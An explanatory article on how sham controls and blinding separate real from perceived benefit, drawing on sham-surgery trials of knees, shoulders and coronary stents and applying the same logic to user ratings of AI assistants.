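# Using sham controls and blinding to tell perceived benefit from real benefit

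## What a report of benefit contains and what blinding removes

A sham imitates the outward features of a treatment or tool but omits the part that people believe produces the benefit. Examples include a sugar pill, an operation in which the surgeon opens the skin but repairs nothing, and a program that displays "AI support is on" but provides no support. Blinding means keeping users, raters or staff from knowing which option a person received or is judging. Researchers combine the two when outcomes are self-reported, such as pain, sleep or satisfaction, because people often report much the same results with a good sham as with the original.

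*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, credits Benjamin Franklin with the first blinded experiment. He blindfolded people so they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular eighteenth-century healing technique, and showed that it had no real effect. Drug researchers now use shams routinely, and surgeons use them less often. In the last few years, researchers who study how people use computers have begun to try them on AI tools.

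A patient may say that an operation relieved her knee pain, and an office worker may give a new AI assistant nine out of ten. Both are probably sincere, but at least five things can make such reports more favorable, and only one of them is the effect of the operation or the assistant itself.

### The five parts of an improvement

- Natural course is the change that would have come anyway. A cold clears up in a week or so, tablet or no tablet.
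- Regression to the mean is a statistical artefact of picking people at an extreme reading. A clinic that admits only patients who rate their pain at 7 or more will catch some who overrated it that morning, and they will give a lower number next time although nothing in the knee has changed.
- The context effect is the part that comes from the ritual, attention, description and expectation around a treatment. A patient hurts less after a surgeon has listened to her for half an hour and promised a good result.
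- Response bias is a change in what people report without a change in what they experience. A patient whose knee aches exactly as before tells the surgeon that it is a bit better, thank you.
- The specific effect is the part that the component under test causes. The surgeon takes out a loose fragment, and the joint stops locking.

Many accounts use fewer categories. *Contextual effects* (Saueressig, Pedder and colleagues, 2024) follows a common division into three: specific effects, contextual effects, and a non-specific remainder made up of natural course, regression to the mean and the effect of knowing that one is being observed. It treats response bias separately, as a measurement problem. Response bias has its own category here because a questionnaire answer given out of politeness looks the same as one that reflects relief. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible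 and worthwhile* (Wartolowska, Beard and Carr, 2018) mentions patients who report improvement because it would be impolite not to. *Treatment expectations but not preference affect outcome* points out that a question such as "Do you feel better?" can also invite a yes.

Regression to the mean can make patients appear to improve without treatment. If each measured score is a true score plus random error, someone who scores *x* today will score, on average, *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) on a second measurement, even if her true score has not changed. Here *m* is the population average and *r* is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects true differences between people. On a hypothetical questionnaire with an average of 5 and an *r* of 0.8, patients who enter with an 8 will average 7.4 the second time, an apparent improvement of 0.6 points. *Assessing regression to the mean effects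 in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton found the same pattern in human heights, since tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves.

Some writers also use the term for real fluctuation. People tend to seek care when their symptoms are worse than usual, and the symptoms then drift back towards their ordinary level. That drift is a true change, so it belongs under natural course here. The distinction hardly matters for choosing a control group, since an untreated group experiences both, but it does matter for deciding when to take the "before" measurement.

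Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, looked at 8,744 patients of a Stockholm clinic that delivers psychotherapy over the internet. The patients filled in a symptom questionnaire when they referred themselves and again when they first logged in for treatment, typically about seven weeks later. By then most groups had improved. Insomnia scores had fallen from 21.0 to 18.5 on a 28-point scale, and depression scores from 25.5 to 23.1 on a 54-point scale (social anxiety fell on one questionnaire and not on another). Waiting time accounted for only about 8 per cent of the drop in insomnia and 19 per cent of the drop in depression, which suggests that most of the improvement was not symptoms gradually returning to normal. Patients may exaggerate a little when they ask for help, the assessment interview may itself be a relief, or measurement error may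 explain much of the drop. The data cannot separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, a clinic that uses the screening score as its starting point will credit the therapy with improvement that happened before treatment began.

### What an untreated group and a sham each take out

A single patient's report combines these parts into one number, and questioning the patient cannot separate them. Researchers separate them by comparing groups, which works only if the groups are alike at the start. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in both known and unknown characteristics.

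If one group receives no treatment, natural course and regression to the mean affect it just as they affect the treated group, so they cancel when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. The context effect and response bias do not cancel, because the untreated patients had no ritual to respond to and no surgeon to please. Patients in a blinded sham group have the same appointments, hear the same description and feel the same pull towards politeness as the treated patients, so they lack only the component under test. Harris (2021), in *When the placebo effect is not an effect*, says the best way to measure the specific effect of surgery is to keep everything equal except the specific part of the procedure.

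The following figures are invented. Three randomly assigned groups of patients rate their pain from 0 to 10 before treatment and again some months later.

| Group (invented figures) | Average fall in pain | What the fall contains |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.0 | Natural course and regression to the mean |
| Sham procedure | 2.5 | The same, plus context effect and response bias |
| Real procedure | 2.7 | The same again, plus the specific effect |

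A surgeon who surveyed only the operated patients, before and after, would credit the procedure with 2.7 points. A researcher with an untreated group but no sham would credit it with 1.7. The specific effect is 2.7 minus 2.5, or 0.2. This subtraction is sound only if the parts add, so that the ritual contributes as much alongside a working procedure as it does alone. Saueressig and colleagues accept this assumption as a default, but other researchers dispute it.

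The 1.5-point difference between the untreated group and the sham group includes both the context effect and response bias, and this design cannot separate them. Howick, Friedemann and colleagues (2013), in *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?*, note that polite patients on a sham may report improvement they never felt. Untreated patients know they are untreated, and Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, add that those who feel deprived of treatment may judge their own progress harshly. Both biases inflate the difference. However, untreated patients in a trial still meet staff and answer questions about their health, and some of them probably benefit from the attention, which reduces the difference.

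People often misread such a table in two ways. Some call the whole 2.5 points "the placebo effect", although 1.0 of them would have occurred without the sham. Krogsbøll and colleagues searched the website of the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, for that phrase and found this mistake in 90 per cent of the articles. Others divide 2.5 by 2.7 and conclude that context produces 93 per cent of the benefit. Saueressig and colleagues identified eight meta-analyses that used a ratio of this kind. In the invented trial, the context effect and response bias together account for 1.5 of the 2.7 points, or 56 per cent.

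The 0.2 is also an imprecise estimate. If individual changes in pain have a standard deviation of 2 points and each group has 100 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the specific effect runs from about −0.35 to 0.75, which is compatible with either a useless procedure or a modestly useful one. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus 0.2 would take about 770 patients in each group. A sham removes bias but not random error, so large samples are needed to measure the small differences that remain after a good sham.

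The invented example is bleaker than the average. Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled 37 real trials that each had an untreated group, a sham group and an active treatment group, covering 2,900 patients and eight conditions. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations with no treatment, 0.44 with a sham and 1.01 with the active treatment. Spontaneous change made up 24 per cent of the improvement in treated patients and the sham added 20 per cent, which leaves a little over half for the treatment itself. The intervals around these figures are wide, and the split differed a good deal by condition. Spontaneous change alone accounted for 45 per cent of the improvement in nausea and 35 per cent in depression. The treatment's share may also be too high, because patients can often tell what they are getting with treatments such as acupuncture and hypnosis, which were common in these trials, and the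 reviewers suspect that failed blinding inflated some results.

The sham's contribution in the example is also large. Saueressig and colleagues cite a Cochrane systematic review that compared shams with no treatment for pain in 60 trials. The average difference was roughly 5 points on a 100-point scale, or half a point on the scale above, compared with 1.5 points in the example.

### Who has to be blind

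A sham that everyone can recognise equalises very little between the groups. A patient who knows that her surgeon repaired nothing has little reason to expect relief and no reason to report it out of politeness. The sham therefore needs blinding, which involves other people as well as the patient.

Participants (patients or users) bias their own reports and behave differently when they know which group they are in. Someone who knows that she is in the control group may ignore the instructions, look for help elsewhere or leave. Wartolowska and colleagues put the drop-out rate at about 4 per cent in blinded trials and 7 per cent in unblinded ones. The people who leave are unlikely to be a random selection, so their missing scores can bias the results.

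Providers are the people who deliver the treatment or tool, such as surgeons, nurses, or trainers who introduce staff to new software. According to *Planning a clinical research study*, providers who know which treatment each participant was assigned can pass their own enthusiasm or doubt on to the patient, offer extra treatment to one group, adjust doses, or encourage some participants more than others to stay in the study. A surgeon generally cannot be blinded to the operation she performs, so trials usually keep her away from the patient afterwards.

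Raters judge the outcome, for example by scoring a scan or marking a piece of writing. An unblinded rater tends to see what she expects. In one comparison that Wartolowska and colleagues describe, unblinded raters over-rated the treated patients but did not under-rate the controls. Raters can often be blinded when nobody else can, since a photograph or an anonymous text can go to someone outside the study. However, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for planning trials, makes explicit that the patient is the rater when the outcome is the patient's own report. Using an independent assessor does not help in that case.

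Analysts can bias the result even though they never meet a participant. They choose which time point to emphasise, which outcome to put first and which participants to exclude. If they know which group received the treatment, they can more easily make these choices to suit the result they want. Blinding analysts is the easiest kind of blinding, because a colleague only has to label the groups A and B until the analysis is complete.

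The phrase "double blind" doesn't specify which of these people were blinded. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of the researchers behind 200 trials described that way. The researchers had blinded 18 different combinations of people, and in about one trial in five they had not blinded participants, care providers or data collectors. A reader should look for a list of who was unaware of what. Blinding also differs from allocation concealment, which hides the next assignment from the person who enrols participants so that she cannot steer a promising patient into a favoured group. Concealment is always possible, but blinding, which takes effect after assignment, sometimes isn't.

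The size of the distortion without blinding is uncertain. Wartolowska and colleagues cite an estimate that unblinded patients exaggerate effects by 0.56 standard deviations. In the invented trial that would be 1.1 points of pain, more than five times the specific effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined 47 studies in *The impact of blinding on trial results* and reached a milder conclusion. For yes-or-no outcomes, trials with unblinded patients made treatments look about 15 per cent better in terms of odds. They rate the certainty of that figure as low, because trials that skip blinding often skip other precautions too. Their firmer evidence comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded raters judged the same outcomes, where the exaggeration was about 14 per cent. The direction of the error seems fairly secure, but its size in any given study is unknown, so there is no standard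 correction to subtract from an unblinded result.

### Four things to compare with

Anyone who runs or judges a comparison has to decide what the real option should be compared with. There are four choices, and each is used to answer a different question.

| Compare the real option with | Question | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does offering this do more than leaving people alone? | Specific effect, context effect and response bias |
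| A sham | Does the component under test add anything to the ritual around it? | Specific effect, if the blinding holds |
| A rival option | Which of the two should a person choose? | Every difference between the two packages, reputation included unless names are hidden |
| The same option under another description | How much does the description contribute? | The description's share of the context effect, mixed with response bias |

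The choice of control group strongly influences the size of the reported effect. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022), which reviews trials of software that treats medical conditions, observes that the less a control group controls for, the larger the effect looks. A waiting list is the standard example. The people on it know they are waiting, so they do not share the other group's expectation of benefit. A developer's report of a large gain over a waiting list may be accurate, but it answers the first question in the table, and readers will usually take it as an answer to the second.

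A comparison with a rival is often the most useful one for a buyer, but if the two options tie, both may work equally well or neither may have any specific effect. Telling these apart requires earlier evidence that at least one of them beats a sham.

Where nobody can build a convincing sham, researchers often fall back on an active control, a comparison activity that takes similar time and attention but lacks the component under test: ordinary word games, say, against a game that is supposed to train attention. (The phrase has a second meaning. For the US Food and Drug Administration, an active control is an intervention with a known effect, which in the table above would be a rival option.)

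The comparison of descriptions reverses the usual approach by holding the treatment constant and varying what people believe about it. In one version that Saueressig and colleagues discuss, every participant receives a sham, and the researchers tell half that it is real and half that it is inert. Those told it is inert may feel cheated, which could affect what they report. A fuller version, the balanced placebo design, separately varies what people receive and what researchers tell them they receive.

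### The same parts in a satisfaction score

A satisfaction score for an AI assistant has the same components. An employee who starts using an assistant in March and reports in June that work has become easier may have learned the job or come out of a busy season, both of which are part of natural course. If she started using it after an unusually bad week, her next rating of her own productivity will probably be higher with or without the assistant, because of regression to the mean. If her manager chose the product and will see the survey, response bias could easily raise her rating.

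With an AI assistant, reputation and manner play the role that ritual plays in surgery. Users know the company's name, what colleagues have said and perhaps the price before they ask anything, and the assistant then answers quickly and fluently in a confident, friendly tone. All of this can affect a rating without making the answers more correct, especially when users cannot easily check the work. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) questions whether non-experts can reliably tell better models from worse ones. Its working hypothesis is that people will rate a system lower if they believe it is the weaker model, even when the underlying technology is identical.

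Ordinary user studies do little to guard against this. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which participants try a new system and an old one, can see which is which, and may even have instructions that advertise the novelty. Kosch and colleagues searched a major computing library for work on placebo effects and found only four user studies that had compared a sham system with a functioning one.

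Expectancy, meaning what a person believes beforehand that the tool will do for her, needs to be measured separately because it may cause a context effect but doesn't prove that one occurred. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) measures expected performance before use, and workload and usability afterward, because a label can raise expectations without changing the other two. Task measures such as error counts are also useful because politeness can't reduce the number of errors in a spreadsheet, although a user who believes in her tools might try harder.

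Context is harder to separate from the specific effect in AI than in surgery, because a surgeon's bedside manner is separate from the cut, whereas an assistant's tone and its answer arrive in the same sentence. Whether a warm tone counts as context depends on the component under test. A company testing whether its new model reasons better should treat tone as context and hold it constant, unless it is testing a friendlier tone as the treatment itself. Howick and colleagues recall a similar problem in medicine, where researchers once filled the sham capsules in cholesterol trials with olive oil, before evidence appeared that olive oil lowers cholesterol.

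The same four comparisons apply to AI assistants. A user can work without an assistant, or with a sham AI, which researchers present as AI assistance although it gives no help or only random output. She can also try a rival model under identity blinding, which hides each system's name and maker, or the same model under two different names. Hiding the names from an outside panel of judges is much easier than hiding them from her, and doing so keeps the names from influencing the panel's verdict. But if the outcome is her own satisfaction score, she is the rater, and the logo on her screen can still influence her score.

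## How sham operations are built and what the trials found

To design a sham operation, researchers first decide which part of the real one is supposed to produce the benefit. *Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery* (Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues, 2014) calls this part the critical surgical element. When a surgeon trims a torn knee cartilage, the trimming is the critical element, and the anaesthetic, skin cuts and camera only make it possible.

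Next, researchers decide how much of the rest of the operation to keep. Patients will find the sham convincing if it keeps nearly everything, but the sham group then runs more risk, and one of the retained steps might itself help. A sham that keeps very little is safer and probably inert, but patients may see through it. *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery* describes a trial of paring hard skin from arthritic feet, in which clinicians used a blunt-edged scalpel on the sham group. In a cell-transplant trial for Parkinson's disease, surgeons drilled only part of the way through the skulls of the sham group.

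*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* describes how a very mild sham can weaken blinding. In endometrial scratching, a clinician deliberately injures the lining of the womb with a thin tube, in the hope of making pregnancy more likely. The researchers wanted a sham that could not itself cause a small injury, so the clinician placed the tube at the top of the vagina and went no further. The sham was almost certainly inert, but it hurt much less than the real procedure, which gave patients a clue about which one they had received. Removing the difference in pain would have required a general anaesthetic, which the researchers judged impractical.

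### Moseley's knee trial, step by step

In the 1990s American surgeons performed more than 650,000 keyhole operations a year on arthritic knees, at about $5,000 each. In studies without a control group, about half the patients reported less pain, but nobody had shown that the operation cures or slows arthritis. In *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, Moseley, O'Malley and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 180 patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston to one of three procedures. Sixty-one had lavage, in which the surgeon flushed the joint with at least 10 litres of fluid. Fifty-nine had débridement, in which the surgeon also shaved rough cartilage and trimmed torn fragments. The other 60 had a sham débridement.

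1. Before joining, each patient wrote in the medical chart that he or she might receive only placebo surgery, and added: "This placebo surgery will not benefit my knee arthritis."
2. The surgeon learned the assignment from a sealed envelope, which he received only once the patient was in the operating room.
3. Patients in the two real groups had a general anaesthetic and a breathing tube. Sham patients had a tranquilliser and an opioid and breathed for themselves, which is safer but leaves some chance that a patient will remember the operation.
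4. To cover that possibility, the surgeon acted out a débridement. He made three one-centimetre cuts, asked for all the instruments and moved the knee about as if he were working inside it, and the team splashed saline to imitate the sound of the flushing. Nothing entered the joint.
5. The patient stayed in the operating room for as long as a débridement takes, then spent the night in hospital under nurses who did not know which procedure anyone had had.
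6. All three groups got the same walking aids, exercise programme and painkillers. The researchers also monitored how many painkillers people took, since a group in more pain could have hidden it by taking more. Use was similar.
7. Staff who did not know the assignments carried out every follow-up assessment. The surgeon took no part.

Hospital records can easily reveal which procedure a patient was assigned. In the ten-patient pilot for this trial, according to *How do pilot and feasibility studies inform randomised placebo-controlled trials in surgery?*, the surgeons dictated two notes for each operation. One went into the hospital chart and did not specify the procedure. The other contained the details, and the surgeon kept it separately.

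The lighter anaesthetic does not seem to have revealed to patients that they had had the sham. Two weeks after the operation, 13.8 per cent of the sham patients guessed that they had had it, as did 13.2 per cent of those who had had real surgery. One small asymmetry remained. If the surgeon found a badly displaced cartilage tear in a lavage patient, he removed it, because surgeons agree that such a tear should not be left alone. He could not find tears in sham patients because he never inserted the camera. Any bias from this would have favoured real surgery.

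Later teams have moved random assignment closer to the critical step. In FIDELITY, a Finnish trial of surgery for worn and torn knee cartilage, every patient first had a diagnostic look inside the knee, and only then, during the same operation, did the team assign the patient to real or sham surgery, according to *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear*. Everything up to that point is therefore identical, and patients whose knees turn out not to have the condition can drop out before assignment. *Statistical analysis plan for the 5-year and 10-year follow-up assessments* reports that each hospital also kept two further surgeons who did not know the assignments, one to deal with any problems after the operation and the other to do the scheduled check-ups.

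ORBITA-2, a British trial of coronary stents (small mesh tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open), had the most elaborate blinding. *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023) reports that patients wore headphones playing music throughout the procedure. The team sedated each patient until they no longer responded to voice or touch, and only then randomly assigned them to a stent or the sham. Sham patients stayed sedated for at least another 15 minutes without treatment. The team told recovery staff nothing about what had been done, and the people who had been in the room had no further contact with the patient. Both groups went home with the same paperwork and the same two anti-clotting drugs.

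### Two years of scores from Houston

On every measure in this table a lower number is better.

| Measure | When | Sham | Lavage | Débridement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain in the treated knee (0–100) | 1 year | 48.9 | 54.8 | 51.7 |
| | 2 years | 51.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| Arthritis pain generally (0–100) | Before | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| | 2 weeks | 47.9 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| | 1 year | 53.6 | 57.8 | 53.3 |
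| | 2 years | 52.5 | 56.7 | 54.0 |
| Difficulty walking and bending (0–100) | 1 year | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| | 2 years | 53.8 | 51.1 | 56.4 |
| Seconds to walk 30 metres and climb stairs | Before | 48.5 | 50.0 | 52.1 |
| | 2 weeks | 48.3 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| | 1 year | 45.6 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| | 2 years | 47.7 | 53.2 | 52.6 |

Neither real procedure did better than the sham at any point. A small trial can easily miss a modest benefit, so Moseley and colleagues also estimated the smallest difference patients would notice on each scale and checked whether the confidence interval included a benefit that large. For general arthritis pain, that difference was 10 points. At two years the débridement group averaged 1.5 points more pain than the sham group, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 10.8 points worse than the sham to 7.7 points better, which excludes a 10-point benefit. The intervals excluded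 a noticeable benefit in 72 of the 84 comparisons they made. This is much stronger evidence against a benefit than finding "no significant difference".

The débridement group was significantly slower on the walking and stairs test at two weeks and at one year. This is weak evidence that débridement slowed them, because the group was already slower before surgery and the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for the number.

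Several people have objected that the patients and the surgeon were unusual. Of 324 eligible patients, 144 (44 per cent) declined to take part, nearly all the participants were men, and one surgeon did every operation. Moseley and colleagues suspect that people willing to accept a one-in-three chance of a sham were unusually convinced that surgery would help them. If so, the sham may have looked more effective in Houston than it would elsewhere. But patients were randomly assigned to the three groups, so their optimism shouldn't bias the comparison between real and sham surgery. The single surgeon is a more serious worry, because débridement could fail if the surgeon lacks skill. He was an experienced arthroscopist and the team surgeon of a professional basketball club, which lessens the worry but doesn't remove it. *Developing a placebo-controlled trial in surgery* cites these doubts about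 whether the result would apply elsewhere, and reports that a British public funder commissioned a team to design a repeat of the trial. The trials below used more surgeons.

In the Houston trial, the sham patients' arthritis pain was still 7 points below its starting level after two years. Because the trial had no untreated group, nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from the sham and how much from the natural course of the disease, as Moseley and colleagues acknowledge.

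### Tied arteries and torn cartilage

Four decades earlier, surgeons had already used sham surgery to test an operation for angina, the chest pain that comes when the heart muscle gets too little blood. The surgeons tied off the internal mammary arteries, which run down the inside of the chest wall, hoping to redirect blood to the heart. Cobb, Thomas and colleagues (1959), in *An Evaluation of Internal-Mammary-Artery Ligation by a Double-Blind Technic*, compared this with an operation in which the surgeon made the same cuts but left the arteries open. Dimond, Kittle and Crockett made the same comparison a year later in *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*. For their trial, two cardiologists chose patients with a classic history of angina, and each patient also had to have a clearly abnormal heart tracing at rest or during exercise.

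Neither team found that tying the arteries did better than cutting the skin alone. The trials had only 17 and 18 patients, too few to rule out a modest benefit. But surgeons had adopted the operation because the relief looked dramatic, and patients who had only the skin cuts also reported dramatic relief. In their 2014 review, Wartolowska and colleagues list both among the few sham-controlled trials that led to a major change in practice.

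FIDELITY is a modern trial of the same kind. Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues (2013), in *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy versus Sham Surgery for a Degenerative Meniscal Tear*, enrolled 146 people aged 35 to 65 at five Finnish hospitals. All had a meniscus (the pad of cartilage inside the knee) torn by wear rather than injury. Seventy had the torn part trimmed and 76 had the sham. After a year, both groups had improved by more than 20 points on a 100-point knee score, and those who had the trimming had gained 1.6 points less than the sham group (95 per cent interval from 7.2 less to 4.0 more).

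A benefit could take longer to appear, and so could harm from removing cartilage. In April 2026 the team published ten-year results. According to HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years*, 64 of the 70 surgery patients and 69 of the 76 sham patients completed the follow-up, or 91 per cent overall. There was no sign of a delayed benefit. On the first of three patient-reported measures, the surgery group averaged 9.4 points worse than the sham group.

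The British Association for Surgery of the Knee (BASK) objected to how the press reported this. In its *Summary Statement to Guardian Article* (2026), BASK pointed out that the trial excluded people with injury-related tears and people whose knees truly lock, and maintained that surgery helps these patients most. FIDELITY's researchers did exclude anyone with an obvious injury or a recently locked knee, so the trial didn't test whether surgery helps such people, and BASK's claim that it does needs separate evidence.

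Crossover, where patients from the sham group later have the real operation, can also hide a benefit of surgery by making the two groups more alike. FIDELITY's organisers told all patients at the start that they could consider another operation after six months if they were still suffering. In the first year, only five patients from the sham group and two from the surgery group had further knee surgery. That is too few to hide a large effect at twelve months, but a ten-year comparison could be affected more by what patients did in the meantime.

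Without a sham control, a trial can make surgery look more effective. *Knee Arthroscopic Surgery in Middle-Aged Patients With Meniscal Symptoms* describes a trial comparing keyhole surgery plus exercise with exercise alone, in which everyone knew who had received surgery. The surgery group had clearly less knee pain after one year, but the difference was gone at five years. The surgery may have given real but temporary relief, or the difference may have come from hope in the surgery group and disappointment among patients told only to exercise. FIDELITY makes the second explanation more plausible, but it can't settle the question because it enrolled different patients.

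### A shoulder trial with a sham and an untreated group

CSAW (short for "Can Shoulder Arthroscopy Work?") is the most informative trial because it has all three groups of the invented pain trial in the previous section. Some people feel pain when they raise an arm, and the usual theory is that a spur of bone on the shoulder blade rubs against the tendons underneath. In a decompression, the surgeon shaves off the spur and removes soft tissue around it. The number of patients having this operation in England rose from 2,523 in 2000 to 21,355 in 2010.

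Beard, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)*, randomly assigned 313 British patients to decompression (106), a sham (103) or no treatment (104). All had been in pain for at least three months and had already tried exercises and at least one steroid injection. As in the real operation, sham patients had a general anaesthetic, and the surgeon put a camera into the shoulder, inspected it and rinsed it. The surgeon also made the second skin cut that a decompression needs, but passed no instrument through it and removed nothing. Both surgical groups then had one to four sessions of physiotherapy. The untreated patients had one appointment with a shoulder specialist after three months.

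The main outcome was the Oxford Shoulder Score, a questionnaire on pain and function that runs from 0 (worst) to 48 (best).

| Average score | Decompression | Sham | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| 6 months | 32.7 | 34.2 | 29.4 |
| 1 year | 38.2 | 38.4 | 34.3 |

| Difference, adjusted for starting score (95 per cent interval) | 6 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Decompression minus sham | −1.3 (−3.9 to 1.3) | 0.3 (−2.9 to 3.5) |
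| Decompression minus no treatment | 2.8 (0.5 to 5.2) | 3.9 (0.7 to 7.1) |
| Sham minus no treatment | 4.2 (1.8 to 6.6) | 3.6 (0.6 to 6.6) |

Before the trial, Beard and colleagues set 4.5 points as the smallest difference worth having. The interval for decompression against the sham excludes a benefit that large at both times, so shaving the bone seems to add no benefit that patients would notice. Results at six months were similar on a score for strength and movement, which clinicians recorded without knowing the assignments. Decompression and sham differed by 0.3 points out of 100, and each was about 9 points better than no treatment.

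Decompression patients improved by an average of 13 points in a year, and untreated patients improved by nearly 9. Most of the improvement would apparently have happened without the operation, but by the end of the year a quarter of the untreated group had not kept to their assignment, and some of them had chosen to have the operation.

The gap of about 4 points between the sham and no treatment is harder to interpret. It includes the context effect, response bias (including any disappointment among the untreated patients), and the effect of physiotherapy, which only the surgical groups received. The surgeon also rinsed the joint during the sham, which may itself have been a treatment.

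This last possibility is a common objection to shams that go inside the body. If rinsing helps, then decompression and the sham both work, and comparing them hides the benefit. The Houston trial offers some evidence against this. Researchers there tested rinsing separately, and lavage patients did no better than sham patients whose joints nobody had entered. The trial treated arthritic knees, so its result may not apply to shoulders with a different condition. But a team worried that its sham is active could copy the design and add a second sham that stops at the skin.

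Even if the sham helped, it may not have helped enough to matter. Beard and colleagues consider whether any keyhole procedure on the shoulder is effective, whatever the mechanism, but find it more plausible that surgery brings no clinically important benefit. The average differences from no treatment fall short of the 4.5-point threshold for such a benefit, but the confidence intervals extend past it. When the researchers counted only the patients who had received what they were assigned, decompression beat no treatment by 4.6 points at six months and the sham beat it by 5.3. That analysis is less trustworthy, since people who stick to their assignment may differ from people who don't. Still, "uncertain" seems a fairer description of the benefit than "unimportant", and Beard and colleagues use the word "uncertain" in their discussion.

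The trial's main weakness is that many patients did not receive their assigned treatment. By six months, this was true of 23 per cent of the decompression group, 42 per cent of the sham group and 12 per cent of the untreated group. Some people got better on the waiting list and cancelled. In others the surgeon found an unexpected problem, such as a fully torn tendon, and repaired it. When this many patients depart from their assigned treatment, two groups can look similar even if the treatments differ in effect. But among patients who did get their assigned operation, the decompression group scored 0.7 points below the sham group (from 4.2 below to 2.8 above), a range that again excludes a 4.5-point benefit.

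A Finnish team ran a similar comparison and followed its patients for longer. *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement* reports that both groups had improved significantly after 24 months, and that decompression had no clinically relevant advantage over only inspecting the joint. Since two independent trials in different countries agree, the British result is unlikely to be a fluke. A commentary by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, *A surgical procedure for shoulder pain is less effective than previously thought*, raises the possibility that the operation still helps some people, such as those with a pronounced spur. To test this, researchers would have to name the subgroup in advance and compare the operation with a sham in those patients.

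### Stents with and without medication

The stent trials best illustrate that sham controls can also show that a procedure works. Cardiologists widen narrowed heart arteries with a balloon and a stent, mostly to relieve angina. The first blinded trial of whether this works was published in 2017 as *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)*. It included 200 patients, each with one severely narrowed artery. Doctors spent six weeks adjusting the patients' medication to make it as effective as they could, then gave 105 patients a stent and 95 a sham procedure.

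Six weeks later, patients in the stent group could keep going on a treadmill for 28 seconds longer than before, and those in the sham group for 12 seconds longer, as NEJM Journal Watch summarises. The difference of 16.6 seconds was not statistically significant (confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0), and the groups did not differ on angina or quality of life either. However, ultrasound scans of the heart under stress showed a small but significant improvement in blood supply with stents, and *A Narrative Review of Revascularization in Chronic Coronary Syndrome/Disease* notes that patients with worse scans at the start got more relief from angina.

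ORBITA's patients were taking three antianginal drugs on average by the time of the procedure, according to *Long-acting nitrate use before and after revascularization to evaluate angina*. Critics replied that hardly anyone is treated like this in practice. A stent can't relieve angina that drugs have already relieved, so Rajkumar and colleagues designed ORBITA-2 to test stents without antianginal drugs.

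The researchers took patients off their antianginal drugs and had them record every episode of angina in a phone app for two weeks. They kept only those who had at least one episode and whose tests showed a poor blood supply to the heart. That left 301 patients at 14 British hospitals, 151 with stents and 150 with the sham. The main outcome was a daily symptom score that rises with each episode of angina and each dose of medication. The table shows the results after 12 weeks.

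| Outcome at 12 weeks | Stent | Sham | Comparison (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angina symptom score (lower is better) | 2.9 | 5.6 | Odds ratio 2.21 (1.41 to 3.47) |
| Angina episodes per day | 0.3 | 0.7 | Odds ratio 3.44 (2.00 to 5.91) |
| Free of angina, by questionnaire | 39.8% | 15.2% | Odds ratio 3.69 (2.10 to 6.46) |
| Treadmill time, seconds | 700.9 | 641.4 | 59.5 longer (16.0 to 103.0) |

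An odds ratio of 2.21 means that a patient with a stent had a little over twice the odds of a better score. The benefit appeared at once and lasted through the 12 weeks. When they left hospital, patients could not guess their group better than chance, but by the end they did somewhat better, which could have slightly inflated the later self-reports. This is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because scans of blood supply also showed a clear advantage for stents, and staff still could not tell the groups apart.

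So a stent has a specific effect on angina, but a smaller one than its reputation suggests. The extra minute on the treadmill is about what one full-dose antianginal drug achieves (48 to 55 seconds), and well short of the 96 seconds that an unblinded trial three decades earlier reported for balloon angioplasty alone. About 59 per cent of stented patients still had some angina.

ORBITA and ORBITA-2 also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Their confidence intervals for the gain in treadmill time overlap between 16 and 42 seconds, so a true effect of half a minute would fit both. The more interesting difference is that ORBITA tested stents added to three drugs, while ORBITA-2 tested stents in place of them. To interpret a result of "no better than sham", readers need to know what else both groups were receiving.

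### How often surgery beats its sham

In their 2014 review, Wartolowska and colleagues found 53 randomised trials comparing surgery with a sham operation. Surgery did better than the sham in 26 of them (49 per cent), usually by a small margin. Patients who had the sham improved in 39 of the trials.

The original researchers reported that surgery beat the sham in 26 trials. When the reviewers recalculated the results from the published figures, surgery was clearly superior in 12 trials and superior on only some of the main outcomes in 11. There was no significant difference in 24, and six gave too little information to tell. Surgery therefore beat the sham in about half the trials on a generous reading and about a quarter on a strict one.

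More recent evidence from heart medicine is less favourable. *Pulmonary Vein Isolation in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, published in November 2026, cites a meta-analysis of 30 sham-controlled trials of invasive heart and blood-vessel procedures. Only a third of the trials found the procedure significantly better than the sham on the outcome chosen in advance.

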